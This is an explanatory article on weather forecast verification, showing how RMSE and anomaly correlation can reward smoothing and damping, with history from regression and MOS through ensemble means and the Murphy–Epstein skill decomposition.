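# Why RMSE and anomaly correlation can mislead about whether a forecast is sharp as well as accurate

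## What RMSE, anomaly correlation, sharpness and calibration measure

Root mean squared error (RMSE) and anomaly correlation (ACC) are the usual scores for comparing a forecast map with the weather that followed. RMSE gives the typical size of the error, in the units of the forecast. ACC is high when the forecast has its unusually high and unusually low values in the right places. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) still counts ACC over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics as a primary headline score. A forecaster can often improve both scores by smoothing the map, without having learned anything new about the weather.

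A made-up example illustrates this with two five-day forecasts of air pressure at fifteen places, spaced 200 km apart along a west–east line. The table gives departures from normal in hectopascals (hPa) and leaves out eight places where all three rows would read +5.

| Place | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +5 | −15 | −30 | −15 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Detailed forecast | +5 | +5 | −15 | −30 | −15 | +5 | +5 |
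| Smooth forecast | +1 | −6 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −6 | +1 |

The detailed forecast places a storm of exactly the right depth and shape 200 km too far east. The smooth forecast shows only a shallow trough, too weak to prompt anyone to prepare for a storm. Yet the smooth forecast has a lower RMSE (7.7 hPa against 9.1) and a higher anomaly correlation (0.69 against 0.62). It contains no extra information, because each of its values is the average of five neighbouring values in the detailed forecast.

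Blurring can also lower the RMSE of a real forecast. Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Outlook*, took a five-day forecast from the American global weather model for 5 February 2021, the time of Storm Darcy in north-western Europe. When they blurred its map of precipitable water, the total moisture in the column of air above each place, the RMSE fell by 0.1 kg/m². A neural network they had trained to correct the same model lowered the RMSE by 0.28 kg/m², and its map was also blurrier than the original.

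### Fields, climatology and anomalies

A forecast field gives the values of one quantity, such as temperature at a certain height, on a grid of points at one future time. It is usually compared with an analysis, a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere that blends observations with a short earlier forecast. So the "observed" values in this literature are often analysis values.

Climatology is the long-term average for a place and time of year. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global weather models, for example, averages the years 1990 to 2019 separately for each grid point, day of the year and time of day. It smooths these averages over a 61-day window around each date, with less weight towards the ends. The smoothing removes noise but also slightly flattens the seasonal cycle.

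An anomaly is a forecast or observed value minus climatology. Without this subtraction, even a poor forecast would correlate highly with observations, because it would still have winter colder than summer and the poles colder than the equator.

### The two scores and their notation

Let $f_i$, $o_i$ and $c_i$ be the forecast, observed and climatological values at grid point $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}.$$

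The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are proportional to the area of each grid cell. Cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles, with a cell at 60° latitude having about half the area of one at the equator, so equal weights would give the polar regions too much influence. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the same expression without the square root.

For ACC, write the anomalies as $f'_i=f_i-c_i$ and $o'_i=o_i-c_i$, with a bar for their weighted average over the map. Their standard deviations are

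$$s_f=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(f'_i-\bar f')^2},\qquad s_o=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(o'_i-\bar o')^2},$$

and the anomaly correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f'_i-\bar f')(o'_i-\bar o')}{s_f\,s_o}.$$

An anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1 means the forecast pattern of anomalies matches the real one perfectly, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the forecast pattern is exactly reversed. By ECMWF's rule of thumb, a forecast with an ACC below 0.6 no longer places large weather systems well enough to be useful.

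Rasp and colleagues do not subtract the map averages $\bar f'$ and $\bar o'$, but ECMWF does in its operational scores. The two versions give nearly the same result when the forecast has little overall bias.

The quantity $s_f$ is called activity. It measures how strongly a forecast departs from normal, and smoothing lowers it. In the fifteen-place example, the observed pressures and the detailed forecast both have an activity of 10.5 hPa, while the smooth forecast has 6.2 hPa.

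RMSE, ACC and activity are tied together by an identity. If $b$ is the average error over the whole map, then

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2=b^2+s_f^2+s_o^2-2\,r\,s_f\,s_o.$$

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, explain the identity as a triangle whose corners are the climatology, the forecast and the truth. After the map averages are subtracted, the side from climatology to the forecast has length $s_f$, the side from climatology to the truth has length $s_o$, and the third side is the error. The correlation $r$ is the cosine of the angle at the climatology corner, so the identity is the cosine rule plus the bias term.

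*An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) gives a typical activity of 94 m, an RMSE of 53 m and an ACC of 83% for six-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Putting $s_f=s_o=94$ and $b=0$ into the identity yields an ACC of 84%, close to the reported 83%. With equal activity and no bias, an ACC of 0.5 corresponds to an RMSE of $s_o$, the same as a forecaster would get by issuing climatology every day.

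The identity also shows why activity should be reported with the other two scores, since RMSE depends on $s_f$ as well as on $r$. The official definitions on ECMWF's site make mean error, RMSE and anomaly correlation mandatory, but the size of the anomalies appears only in a further list. Some developers of neural weather models now report it. *Learning to Advect* (2026) plots activity against ACC, on the grounds that neither RMSE nor ACC directly measures whether a forecast keeps the amplitude of real variability.

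However, a forecast can lose small-scale detail with little change in its activity. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) compared PanguWeather, a neural model, with ECMWF's physical model. PanguWeather's maps visibly lacked small-scale structure, but its activity was about the same as the physical model's because large weather systems account for most of the variance. Detecting this kind of blur requires a power spectrum, which breaks the variance down by spatial scale.

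### Ensembles and post-processing

Small errors in a weather model's starting state grow quickly, so forecasting centres run the model many times. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast in it, called a member, is one way the weather might develop. ECMWF's ensemble has one unperturbed run and 50 more with slightly altered starting conditions and model physics.

Averaging the members at every grid point gives the ensemble mean, which scores very well. In ECMWF's results for July 2023 to June 2024, the ensemble mean had the same ACC for 500 hPa height at day 9 as a single member had at day 7. ECMWF takes this as support for preferring the ensemble mean in practical forecasting, but Rasp and colleagues warn that it "does not represent a realistic forecast". Their example is Hurricane Laura in 2020, whose strength and location the ensemble mean missed because it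 averaged several different hurricane tracks. These views are compatible because the ensemble mean can be a good guide to the expected temperature in a given town next week even though it is a poor guide to what a hurricane will look like when it arrives.

Post-processing is the statistical correction of a model's output. A forecasting service estimates how past forecasts differed from the outcomes that followed, then corrects new forecasts for that difference. In the simplest linear version, the corrected value is $\alpha+\beta f$, where $f$ is the original forecast and the service fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). A non-linear method such as a neural network can make the correction depend on combinations of circumstances, such as humidity and wind direction together. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) review the full range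 of methods in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*. They name two faults that make post-processing necessary: systematic bias, and ensembles whose members are too close together or too far apart.

### Two meanings of sharpness

The word "sharp" can describe a map or a probability distribution. A map is sharp if it keeps realistic fine detail and strong extremes; otherwise it is blurred. A predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, is sharp if it is narrow.

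RMSE does not directly measure sharpness, whether that means the detail in an image or the concentration of a forecast distribution. In *Measuring Sharpness of AI-Generated Meteorological Imagery*, Ebert-Uphoff, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) point out that a pixel-by-pixel comparison "reveals nothing about the level of detail included in either image". In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define sharpness as the concentration of the forecast distributions. They stress that it is a property of the forecasts only, so it can be measured before the outcome is known.

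In the fifteen-place example, every map in an ensemble can be sharp while the distribution at a single place is wide. Suppose the ensemble has five members, each with the full storm (−15, −30, −15), centred on place 6 in the first member, place 7 in the second, and so on up to place 10. At place 8 the members have values of +5, −15, −30, −15 and +5. Their average is −10, and the ensemble mean matches the smooth forecast in the table at every place. If storms in this situation occur at each of the five positions equally often, the distribution is correct and the smooth map is its correct centre. But no member has a value of −10 at any place, and no real outcome would either.

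With better information, the forecaster might narrow the storm's centre to places 7, 8 and 9. The average at place 8 would then be −20, so a narrower distribution makes the mean map less blurred. It doesn't sharpen the individual members, which were already sharp.

Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues describe the same contrast between two kinds of neural network. A network trained to minimise something like RMSE produces roughly the average of all possible maps, and its uncertainty appears as blur. A generative network produces single, crisp samples of the possible maps, and its uncertainty appears only as differences between samples, so someone who sees just one may well trust it too much. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) cites the opposite case, a large ensemble that was well calibrated even though every member was too smooth, and treats a good ensemble and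 a sharp field as distinct problems.

Whether a sharper map is better depends on its use. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues would probably put accuracy of location first when estimating the chance of rain at one spot. They think realistic features may matter more when judging how severe a rain event will be, even if those features are somewhat out of place.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 60 of them. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, state the general rule that events with a forecast probability $p$ should occur with relative frequency $p$. In the five-member ensemble, three members have −15 or lower at place 8, so the forecast probability of pressure that low is 60%. If the ensemble is calibrated,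 pressure should be that low on about 60% of similar occasions. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together with their outcomes, so it can't be judged from a single storm.

A rough check of an ensemble's calibration compares the spread of its members with the RMSE of their mean. Rasp and colleagues note that the ratio should be 1 in a well-calibrated ensemble, though a ratio of 1 does not prove calibration. The five-member example passes this check because its spread is 8.5 hPa and its mean also has an RMSE of 8.5 hPa when each of the five storm positions is used once as the outcome.

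A forecast can be calibrated and still give little information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery illustrate this with a simulation in which the current state of the atmosphere is a number $\mu$, drawn each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. A climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. In the long run, both forecasters' 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7 units wide.

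If a forecast is narrow but not calibrated, the outcome will fall outside its stated range too often. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls such a forecast untrustworthy, and a calibrated but wide one uninformative. The usual aim, set out by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, is the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. Scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) assess both properties at once.

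### The question for forecast comparisons

When one forecast beats another on RMSE and ACC, its values were closer to the observed ones and its pattern of anomalies matched the observed pattern better. It may still contain no more information about the coming weather, because smoothing alone can improve both scores, as it did in the fifteen-place example. The scores also don't measure calibration, since a single map states no probabilities. The effect of smoothing matters when a service has to choose between a linear correction and a neural network, because the two may smooth by different amounts. In the Storm Darcy case, the network's gain in RMSE was nearly three times that of a plain blur, but we can't tell from these two figures how much of the gain came from smoothing and how much from a better forecast of the moisture. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the field still needed foundational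 work on "objectively measuring a sharp and correct forecast".

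## Regression forecasts and the reward for damping, 1950s to 1970s

Smoothing a forecast map changes the pattern of its anomalies and also shrinks them. Damping only shrinks them, by multiplying every anomaly by the same number between zero and one. This lowers the activity $s_f$ but doesn't change the correlation $r$ with the observed anomalies. Linear regression damps forecasts automatically, and the US Weather Bureau began using it for its five-day temperature forecasts in the late 1950s. Meteorologists have disagreed ever since about whether to undo the damping.

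### How damping lowers the squared error

The identity that ties MSE to activity and correlation takes only a few lines to derive. Climatology cancels out of the error, so $f_i-o_i=f'_i-o'_i$. If $b=\bar f'-\bar o'$ is the average error over the map, then

$$f_i-o_i=b+(f'_i-\bar f')-(o'_i-\bar o').$$

Now square both sides and take the weighted average over the map. The products containing $b$ drop out because each bracket averages to zero. The squared brackets average to $s_f^2$ and $s_o^2$, and the product of the two brackets averages to $r\,s_f\,s_o$ by the definition of correlation. This gives

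$$\mathrm{MSE}=b^2+s_f^2+s_o^2-2\,r\,s_f\,s_o.$$

Completing the square in $s_f$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{MSE}=b^2+(s_f-r\,s_o)^2+(1-r^2)\,s_o^2.$$

Only the middle term depends on activity. For a given positive $r$, it is zero when $s_f=r\,s_o$, and the MSE of an unbiased forecast is then $(1-r^2)\,s_o^2$, the minimum that rescaling can reach. Since $r$ is below 1 for any imperfect forecast, the activity that minimizes MSE is always below the real activity. A forecast with realistic activity, $s_f=s_o$, has an MSE that exceeds this minimum by $(1-r)^2s_o^2$.

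The table gives the MSE of an unbiased forecast when the observed activity is 1.

| Correlation $r$ | Realistic activity ($s_f=1$) | Damped ($s_f=r$) | Climatology ($s_f=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $r=0.6$, a forecast with realistic activity has an MSE of $1+1-1.2=0.80$. Multiplying its anomalies by 0.6 lowers this to $0.36+1-0.72=0.64$, a cut of one fifth without any new information. At $r=0.5$, a forecast with realistic activity has an MSE of 1, the same as climatology, but multiplying its anomalies by 0.5 lowers this to 0.75. Damping reduces the MSE of a poor forecast much more than that of a very good one.

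In the fifteen-place example, multiplying the detailed forecast by 0.62, its correlation with the outcome, lowers its RMSE from 9.1 to 8.2 hPa. It also weakens the centre of the forecast storm from −30 to −19 hPa. The five-place average has an even lower RMSE, 7.7 hPa, because averaging also raises the correlation.

Economists found the same effect. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, split the MSE into a bias term, a "slope" term equal to the middle term above, and a remainder. They examined one set of business forecasts of American spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.2 billion dollars, against 3.8 billion for actual spending, and the slope term made up 44% of the MSE. Shrinking the forecasts towards their average by a factor of about 0.6 would have removed that term, though the factor is calculated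 in hindsight from only ten years of data.

### Regression and Model Output Statistics

Linear regression arrives at the damped optimum by construction. It chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the corrected forecast $\alpha+\beta f$ to minimise the MSE over past cases at one place. The solution has

$$\beta=\frac{r\,s_o}{s_f},$$

where $r$, $s_f$ and $s_o$ now describe variation over the past cases instead of over a map. The activity of the corrected forecast is $\beta s_f=r\,s_o$. If an unbiased model has realistic activity and $r=0.6$, a raw forecast of 10° above normal becomes 6° above normal. With several predictors, the multiple correlation (the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the predictors) takes the place of $r$.

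How strongly a regression damps depends on the data used to fit it. William Klein of the Weather Bureau championed a method later known as "perfect prog", short for perfect prognosis. He related local weather to observed upper-air maps, then put forecast maps into the equations as if they were perfect. Glahn (2020), in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, recounts an early test on winter precipitation in the Tennessee Valley. The equations gave the right category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter with forecast maps. Such equations damp too little because they account for the loose link between the upper air and local weather but not for errors in the forecast maps.

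Model Output Statistics, or MOS, closes that gap. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry developed it at the Weather Bureau and defined it in a 1972 paper as finding a statistical relationship between local weather and the variables that a numerical model forecasts for a given time ahead. The regression therefore uses the model's past forecasts, including their errors, as its predictors. The Bureau issued its first MOS product, surface winds for the eastern United States, in June 1968. By January 1972, MOS rain probabilities had replaced the nationwide chart that forecasters drew by hand. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still described the method as multiple linear regression and listed an allowance for the decline in model skill with lead time among its features.

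That allowance is why MOS forecasts drift towards climatology. A service fits a separate equation for each lead time, and $\beta$ falls as $r$ falls. *Objective Prediction of Daily Surface Temperature* (Klein, Crockett and Dunn, 1965) gives correlations of 0.48 one day ahead, 0.43 two days ahead and 0.33 three days ahead for regression forecasts of maximum temperature at 39 American cities. These were perfect-prog forecasts, but a MOS equation with the same correlations would produce forecasts with 48% of the observed standard deviation one day ahead and 33% three days ahead. Once $r$ reaches zero, the equation returns the long-term average whatever the model predicts.

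Two episodes in Glahn's history fit this account. In late 1969, a change to the main numerical model made it too dry, and the developers of the rain equations stopped using its variables. The new equations explained less of the variance, and their forecasts covered a narrower range. Much later, the developers of Klein's temperature forecasts replaced perfect-prog input with MOS input. These forecasts used earlier forecasts as input for later days, and according to Glahn, the longer-range ones varied less and were more accurate after the change.

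However, MOS damps forecasts according to the model's average skill at a given lead time. An equation with one slope shrinks an anomaly by the same factor whether the model is reliable that day or nearly useless. NOAA lists errors that depend on the weather situation among those MOS does not correct. Suitable extra predictors can help, and a non-linear method that varies the damping with the circumstances can also help in principle.

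### The dispute over inflation

People who relied on these forecasts wanted them to predict heatwaves and cold snaps, which damped forecasts rarely did. In 1959 Klein, Lewis and Enger introduced inflation, which multiplies the regression forecast's departure from the mean by the reciprocal of the multiple correlation. This raises the activity from $r\,s_o$ back to $s_o$. In their example equation for five-day mean temperature at Indianapolis, the factor is 1.28, which implies a correlation of 0.78. They explain that inflation made the forecasts "more acceptable to most consumers" by predicting more of the extremes.

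Their own trial shows the drawback. From January to March 1964, they compared two-day forecasts of maximum temperature at 30 cities, where the observed standard deviation was 8.7°F. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculated from the identity, assuming no bias, and are approximate because the published figures are averages over cities.

| Forecast | Correlation | Standard deviation (°F) | Mean absolute error (°F) | Implied RMSE (°F) | RMSE after ideal damping (°F) |
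|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated regression | 0.51 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Forecasters with the regression as guidance | 0.51 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Local offices' forecasts for shippers | 0.43 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Persistence of today's maximum | 0.34 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The forecasts for shippers had a lower correlation than the inflated regression but also a lower mean absolute error. Klein and colleagues attributed this to the small standard deviation of the shippers' forecasts. The shippers' forecasts also had the lower implied RMSE, but after ideal damping of both sets, the inflated regression has the lower RMSE. Choosing between the two by average error alone would have meant picking the less informative forecast.

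In a 1966 note, Glahn and Roger Allen showed how much inflation increases squared error. Inflation exactly cancels the reduction from damping, so at $r=0.6$ the MSE rises from 0.64 back to 0.80.

The users still had a point, because regression forecasts rarely predict extremes. Suppose the outcome and the forecast follow normal distributions with $r=0.6$, and call a day extreme if its outcome is more than two standard deviations above average. About 228 days in 10,000 are extreme. The regression forecast exceeds that threshold on only about 4 days in 10,000, and the inflated forecast exceeds it on 228. But the inflated forecast is often wrong about which days will be extreme. When it is exactly at the threshold, the average outcome is only 1.2 standard deviations above average, and the chance of an extreme is 16%. A forecaster could state that probability without inflating the forecast. *Event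 Probabilities Associated with Regression Estimates of Predictand Values* (Robinson, 1973) explored both a probabilistic interpretation of regression forecasts and the use of an inflation factor.

Inflation survived in wind forecasting, where strong winds matter most. *AFOS-Era Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (Carter, Dagostaro and colleagues, 1985) reports that the National Weather Service was still adjusting all its MOS wind speeds by the 1959 technique. A later variant, "partial inflation", raises only speeds above the average. Rudack, in *Results of Sensitivity Testing of MOS Wind Speed and Direction Guidance*, used it on forecasts from an American global ensemble. Rudack accepted that it increases the overall mean absolute error, but considered it an effective way to get higher wind speeds into the forecasts. This seems a reasonable trade-off for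 a user who needs a single number and for whom a missed gale is worse than a false alarm. Average error is then a poor basis for comparing the inflated forecast with an uninflated one.

A more basic objection came from von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*. Downscaling estimates local climate from the large-scale output of a climate model, and some researchers in that field had taken up inflation too. Von Storch writes the local variable as

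$$y=a\,x+e,$$

where $x$ is the large-scale variable and $e$ is random variation independent of it. If $x$ and $y$ both have variance 1, then $a$ is their correlation. The regression forecast $ax$ varies less than $y$ because $x$ does not fully determine local weather. Two very similar large-scale situations can bring markedly different rainfall. Inflation multiplies $ax$ by $1/a$, and so treats all the local variation as if it came from $x$.

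This matters especially for climate change studies. If $a=0.6$ and $x$ rises by one unit, $y$ should rise by 0.6 on average, but the inflated series rises by a full unit. Von Storch recommends adding random noise to the regression forecast instead, which restores the variance without exaggerating the response to $x$. The noise may need a realistic structure in space and time.

Von Storch also objects that inflation raises the MSE, but adding noise raises it more. The regression forecast with $a=0.6$ has an MSE of 0.64. Adding independent noise with the missing variance of 0.64 doubles this to 1.28, compared with 0.80 for the inflated forecast and 1.00 for climatology. The case for noise therefore depends on how the series will be used. A study of future landslides, one of the applications von Storch cites, needs local weather that varies realistically over the years, but the exact date of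 each rainy day matters little.

### Leith's ensemble mean and the square root of 2

An ensemble member resembles von Storch's randomised forecast because it consists of a predictable part plus one possible version of the unpredictable part. Leith examined how much forecasters could gain by averaging many members in *Theoretical Skill of Monte Carlo Forecasts* (1974).

In a perfect ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member. At a given place, let the members and the outcome be independent draws from a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The error of a single member $x$ is

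$$x-o=(x-m)-(o-m).$$

Both brackets have variance $v$ and they are independent, so the expected squared error of a single member is $2v$. The mean of a very large ensemble is $m$, and the expected square of its error $m-o$ is only $v$. The RMSE of a single member is therefore $\sqrt 2$ times that of this ideal ensemble mean at every lead time. For the mean of $n$ members, the expected squared error is $v(1+1/n)$, which is within 2% of the limit when $n$ is 50. In the five-member storm example, if the member and the outcome are drawn independently at random from the same five positions, the member has an RMSE of 12.0 hPa, against 8.5 hPa for the mean.

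As lead time grows, the starting conditions stop mattering and $v$ approaches the full climatological variance $s_o^2$. The ensemble mean then becomes climatology, with an RMSE of $s_o$. The RMSE of a single realistic forecast levels off at $\sqrt2\,s_o$, about 41% higher. Setting $r=0$ and $s_f=s_o$ in the decomposition gives the same limit, an MSE of $2s_o^2$. Thorpe and colleagues give a typical activity of 94 m for 500 hPa height, so the RMSE would level off at about 133 m for a single forecast and 94 m for the ensemble mean. An unbiased forecast whose RMSE levels off below $\sqrt2\,s_o$ has less activity than the atmosphere.

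Averaging an ensemble can reduce MSE more than uniform damping can. A member of a perfect ensemble with $r=0.6$ and $s_o=1$ has an MSE of 0.80, which equals $2v$, so $v=0.40$. Multiplying the member by 0.6 lowers its MSE to 0.64, but the mean of a large ensemble has an MSE of 0.40. Averaging does better because it preserves features that all the members share and weakens those that differ between members, whereas multiplication shrinks every feature equally. The forecaster can use the differences between members to see which features are predictable that day.

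Small features usually lose predictability first, so the ensemble mean is smooth. Leith attributed much of the improvement in mean-square skill to this smoothing, which damps erroneous small-scale structure in favour of more predictable large scales. The decomposition also holds separately at each scale, so the best amount of damping differs between scales. In one of Leith's cases, wind forecasts improved most at 6 to 10 days ahead. In another, which roughly matched the resolution of operational models at the time, forecasts improved considerably at 2 to 5 days ahead. These results are theoretical, and a real ensemble gains less if its members share errors, because averaging cannot remove shared errors.

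### When the damped forecast is the right answer

Damping can look like a trick for getting a better score, but for some purposes it gives the best possible forecast. Suppose a forecaster must issue a single number $a$, and that everything the forecaster knows implies a distribution of outcomes with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{E}\,(o-a)^2=v+(m-a)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot reduce $v$, and the second term vanishes only at $a=m$. So the conditional mean, the average outcome given the available information, is the right forecast if the user wants one number and the penalty for an error grows with its square. This holds without assuming a normal distribution or a linear relationship. Regression estimates this mean with a straight line, a large ensemble estimates it by averaging, and a neural network trained on MSE estimates it with a more flexible curve.

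A user with other costs may need something else. If tonight's temperature is equally likely to be −4°C or +6°C, the conditional mean is +1°C and its squared error is 25 in either case. Forecasting one of the two real possibilities gives an error of zero half the time and a squared error of 100 the other half, for an average of 50. Someone estimating heating demand with a roughly squared cost should use +1°C. But a road crew that sees only this number might leave the roads untreated despite an even chance of frost, and would be better served by the probability. (Later work on scoring made it a formal requirement that the score match the quantity requested.)

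A physical weather model should produce storms as strong as real ones, so low activity is a fault, even though it may lower the RMSE. In a conditional mean, low activity is expected, and the amount is informative because a true conditional mean always has $s_f=r\,s_o$. Its activity should therefore rise when the forecaster learns something new. If a neural network raised $r$ from the 0.6 of a linear correction to 0.7, and both were true conditional means, the MSE would fall from 0.64 to 0.51 while the activity rose from 0.6 to 0.7. If a network lowers the MSE but has less activity than a well-fitted linear correction, either its forecast is not a true conditional mean or the linear correction was too active to begin with.

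## Anomaly correlation and what it leaves out, 1970s and 1980s

Uniformly damping the forecast anomalies lowers RMSE but leaves anomaly correlation (ACC) unchanged, because ACC does not measure whether the anomalies are the right size. A forecaster can still raise ACC by smoothing out details that the model predicts badly.

### Where the 0.6 threshold came from

In the 1960s, researchers estimated the limit of predictability by running a model twice from slightly different starting states. They placed the limit at the time when the two forecasts differed as much as two weather maps picked at random. Bengtsson (1981), in *Numerical prediction of atmospheric blocking*, saw little practical meaning in this definition, because a forecaster would have done better by issuing climatology long before that point. Bengtsson preferred the limit of "useful predictability", which Döös had suggested in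 1970. This limit is reached when the forecast's RMSE equals that of climatology.

Anthony Hollingsworth and colleagues at ECMWF applied this test to ten-day forecasts in 1979. According to Bengtsson, the results agreed quite well with an independent subjective evaluation of the same forecasts, and the corresponding ACC was around 0.6. ECMWF had already issued a report on forecasts of this kind, *Comparison of medium range forecasts made with two parameterisation schemes* (Hollingsworth, Arpe and colleagues, 1978), and a journal paper followed in 1980. Forecasters still use the 0.6 threshold, but the evidence for it was thin. It came from seven starting dates in February 1976, and useful predictability ranged from less than five days to more than eight.

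ACC was already in use by 1972, when Miyakoda and colleagues applied it to extended winter forecasts in the version that does not subtract the map averages. Some experiments of the late 1960s had instead correlated the forecast change since the starting map with the observed change. That method can give worthless forecasts a positive score. If the starting map, the forecast and the outcome are unrelated and equally variable, the two changes still have a correlation of 0.5, because both are measured from the same starting map. Subtracting climatology instead of the starting map largely avoids this problem.

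Early forecasts soon fell below the threshold. Bengtsson put useful predictability at four to six days in the experiments of Miyakoda, Hollingsworth and others. *Monthly Mean Forecast Experiments with the GISS Model*, a NASA report from the 1970s, found that forecasts generally had little or no advantage over climatology after about three to seven days.

The threshold is higher than 0.5, the ACC at which an unbiased forecast with realistic activity only matches climatology. If the forecast's activity is 20% too high, the ACC needed to match climatology rises to 0.6, since $1.2^2+1-2\times0.6\times1.2=1$. Excess activity may therefore explain part of the gap. Bengtsson noted that every numerical model he knew of produced systematic errors with a characteristic geographical pattern, and such a pattern can raise activity without improving the correlation.

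An ACC of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every kind of forecast. An ensemble mean with ideal activity still has an MSE 25% below climatology's when its ACC is 0.5. But the threshold was also meant to reflect whether a forecaster would find the map useful, and a lower MSE doesn't show that.

ACC became a common measure of progress anyway. Roman, Miguez-Macho and colleagues (2004), in *Intercomparison of global research and operational forecasts*, reported that models' ACC fell to 0.6 after 6.5 to 7 days in the winter of 1993. By 2003, an improved operational model had gained 36 hours. An unchanged research model also gained six hours, so not all of the improvement in such scores comes from better models. Better starting data or a more predictable winter could account for those six hours. ECMWF's long-term progress chart, which the National Academies reproduce, shows the ACC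 of 500 hPa height at 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. Thorpe and colleagues began their 2013 review of ECMWF's performance by noting that ACC had barely changed for more than three years despite several new versions of the model.

The weather also affects ACC. Bengtsson's main example was a forecast from 16 January 1979, before a large, slow-moving high blocked the usual westerly winds over the North Atlantic. For the largest waves in the atmosphere, ACC fell only from 0.95 to 0.80 over eight days. Bengtsson attributed these very high correlations to the large changes in the weather during the episode. For example, suppose a forecast equals the outcome plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 60 m. If the standard deviation of the observed anomalies doubles from 60 m to 120 m, ACC rises from 0.71 to 0.89, while the RMSE stays at 60 m.

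### Potential skill and actual skill

If a forecaster multiplies every anomaly by a positive number $k$ and adds a constant $c$, the new anomalies are $kf'_i+c$. Subtracting the map average removes $c$. The covariance in the numerator of ACC and the activity $s_f$ in its denominator are both multiplied by $k$, which cancels. So ACC ignores a uniform bias as well as a uniform change in the size of the anomalies. (Without the subtraction of map averages, a bias does affect the score.)

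In the fifteen-place example, the detailed forecast has an ACC of 0.62. Adding 20 hPa everywhere raises its RMSE from 9.1 to 22.0 hPa. Dividing its anomalies by ten instead leaves the deepest point of its storm only 3 hPa below normal. The ACC is still 0.62 in both cases.

Murphy (1988) split skill scores based on MSE into parts and used the result to document fundamental deficiencies in correlation as a measure of performance. A year later, Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, applied the method to ACC. Their skill score is the fraction by which a forecast lowers the MSE of climatology. If the observed anomalies average zero over the map, dividing the earlier decomposition of MSE by $s_o^2$ gives

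$$1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s_o^2}=r^2-\left(\frac{s_f}{s_o}-r\right)^2-\left(\frac{b}{s_o}\right)^2.$$

Murphy and Epstein call $r^2$ the potential skill. The forecast reaches it only if both of the other terms are zero. The last term is the penalty for mean error. The middle term is the penalty for conditional bias, which means that the average outcome differs from the forecast in a way that depends on the forecast. For example, if days with a forecast of 10° above normal turn out 6° above normal on average, the forecast has a conditional bias. (If the observed anomalies do not average zero, another term appears for the difference between the long-term climatology and the average of the sample.)

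With an ACC of 0.6 and realistic activity, the potential skill is 0.36 but the actual skill is $0.36-0.16=0.20$.

Murphy and Epstein examined a small sample of one- to ten-day height forecasts from an American medium-range model. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. They described the loss as the penalty for keeping weather features in the forecast when those features were no longer predictable.

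As Bonavita and Geer recount, Murphy and Epstein concluded that ACC cannot be fully interpreted without activity and mean error. They also argued that the square of ACC is a fairer measure of potential skill than ACC itself, but that proposal did not catch on.

### Why ACC still rewards selective smoothing

Despite its name, "potential skill" is an upper limit only for post-processing that rescales the whole map by one factor. A forecaster who treats large and small features differently can raise ACC itself.

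Suppose each map is the sum of a large-scale pattern and a small-scale pattern that are uncorrelated with each other. The observed map and the forecast each have a total variance of 1, with 0.8 in the large scales and 0.2 in the small scales. The forecast's large scales have a correlation of 0.8 with the observed ones, and its small scales are uncorrelated with the observed ones.

The covariance between forecast and outcome is then $0.8\times0.8+0\times0.2=0.64$. Both maps have a standard deviation of 1, so ACC is also 0.64, and the MSE is $1+1-2\times0.64=0.72$. Deleting the small scales leaves the covariance at 0.64 but reduces the forecast's activity to $\sqrt{0.8}=0.894$. ACC rises to $0.64/0.894=0.716$, and the MSE falls to $0.8+1-1.28=0.52$.

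| Forecast | Activity | ACC | MSE |
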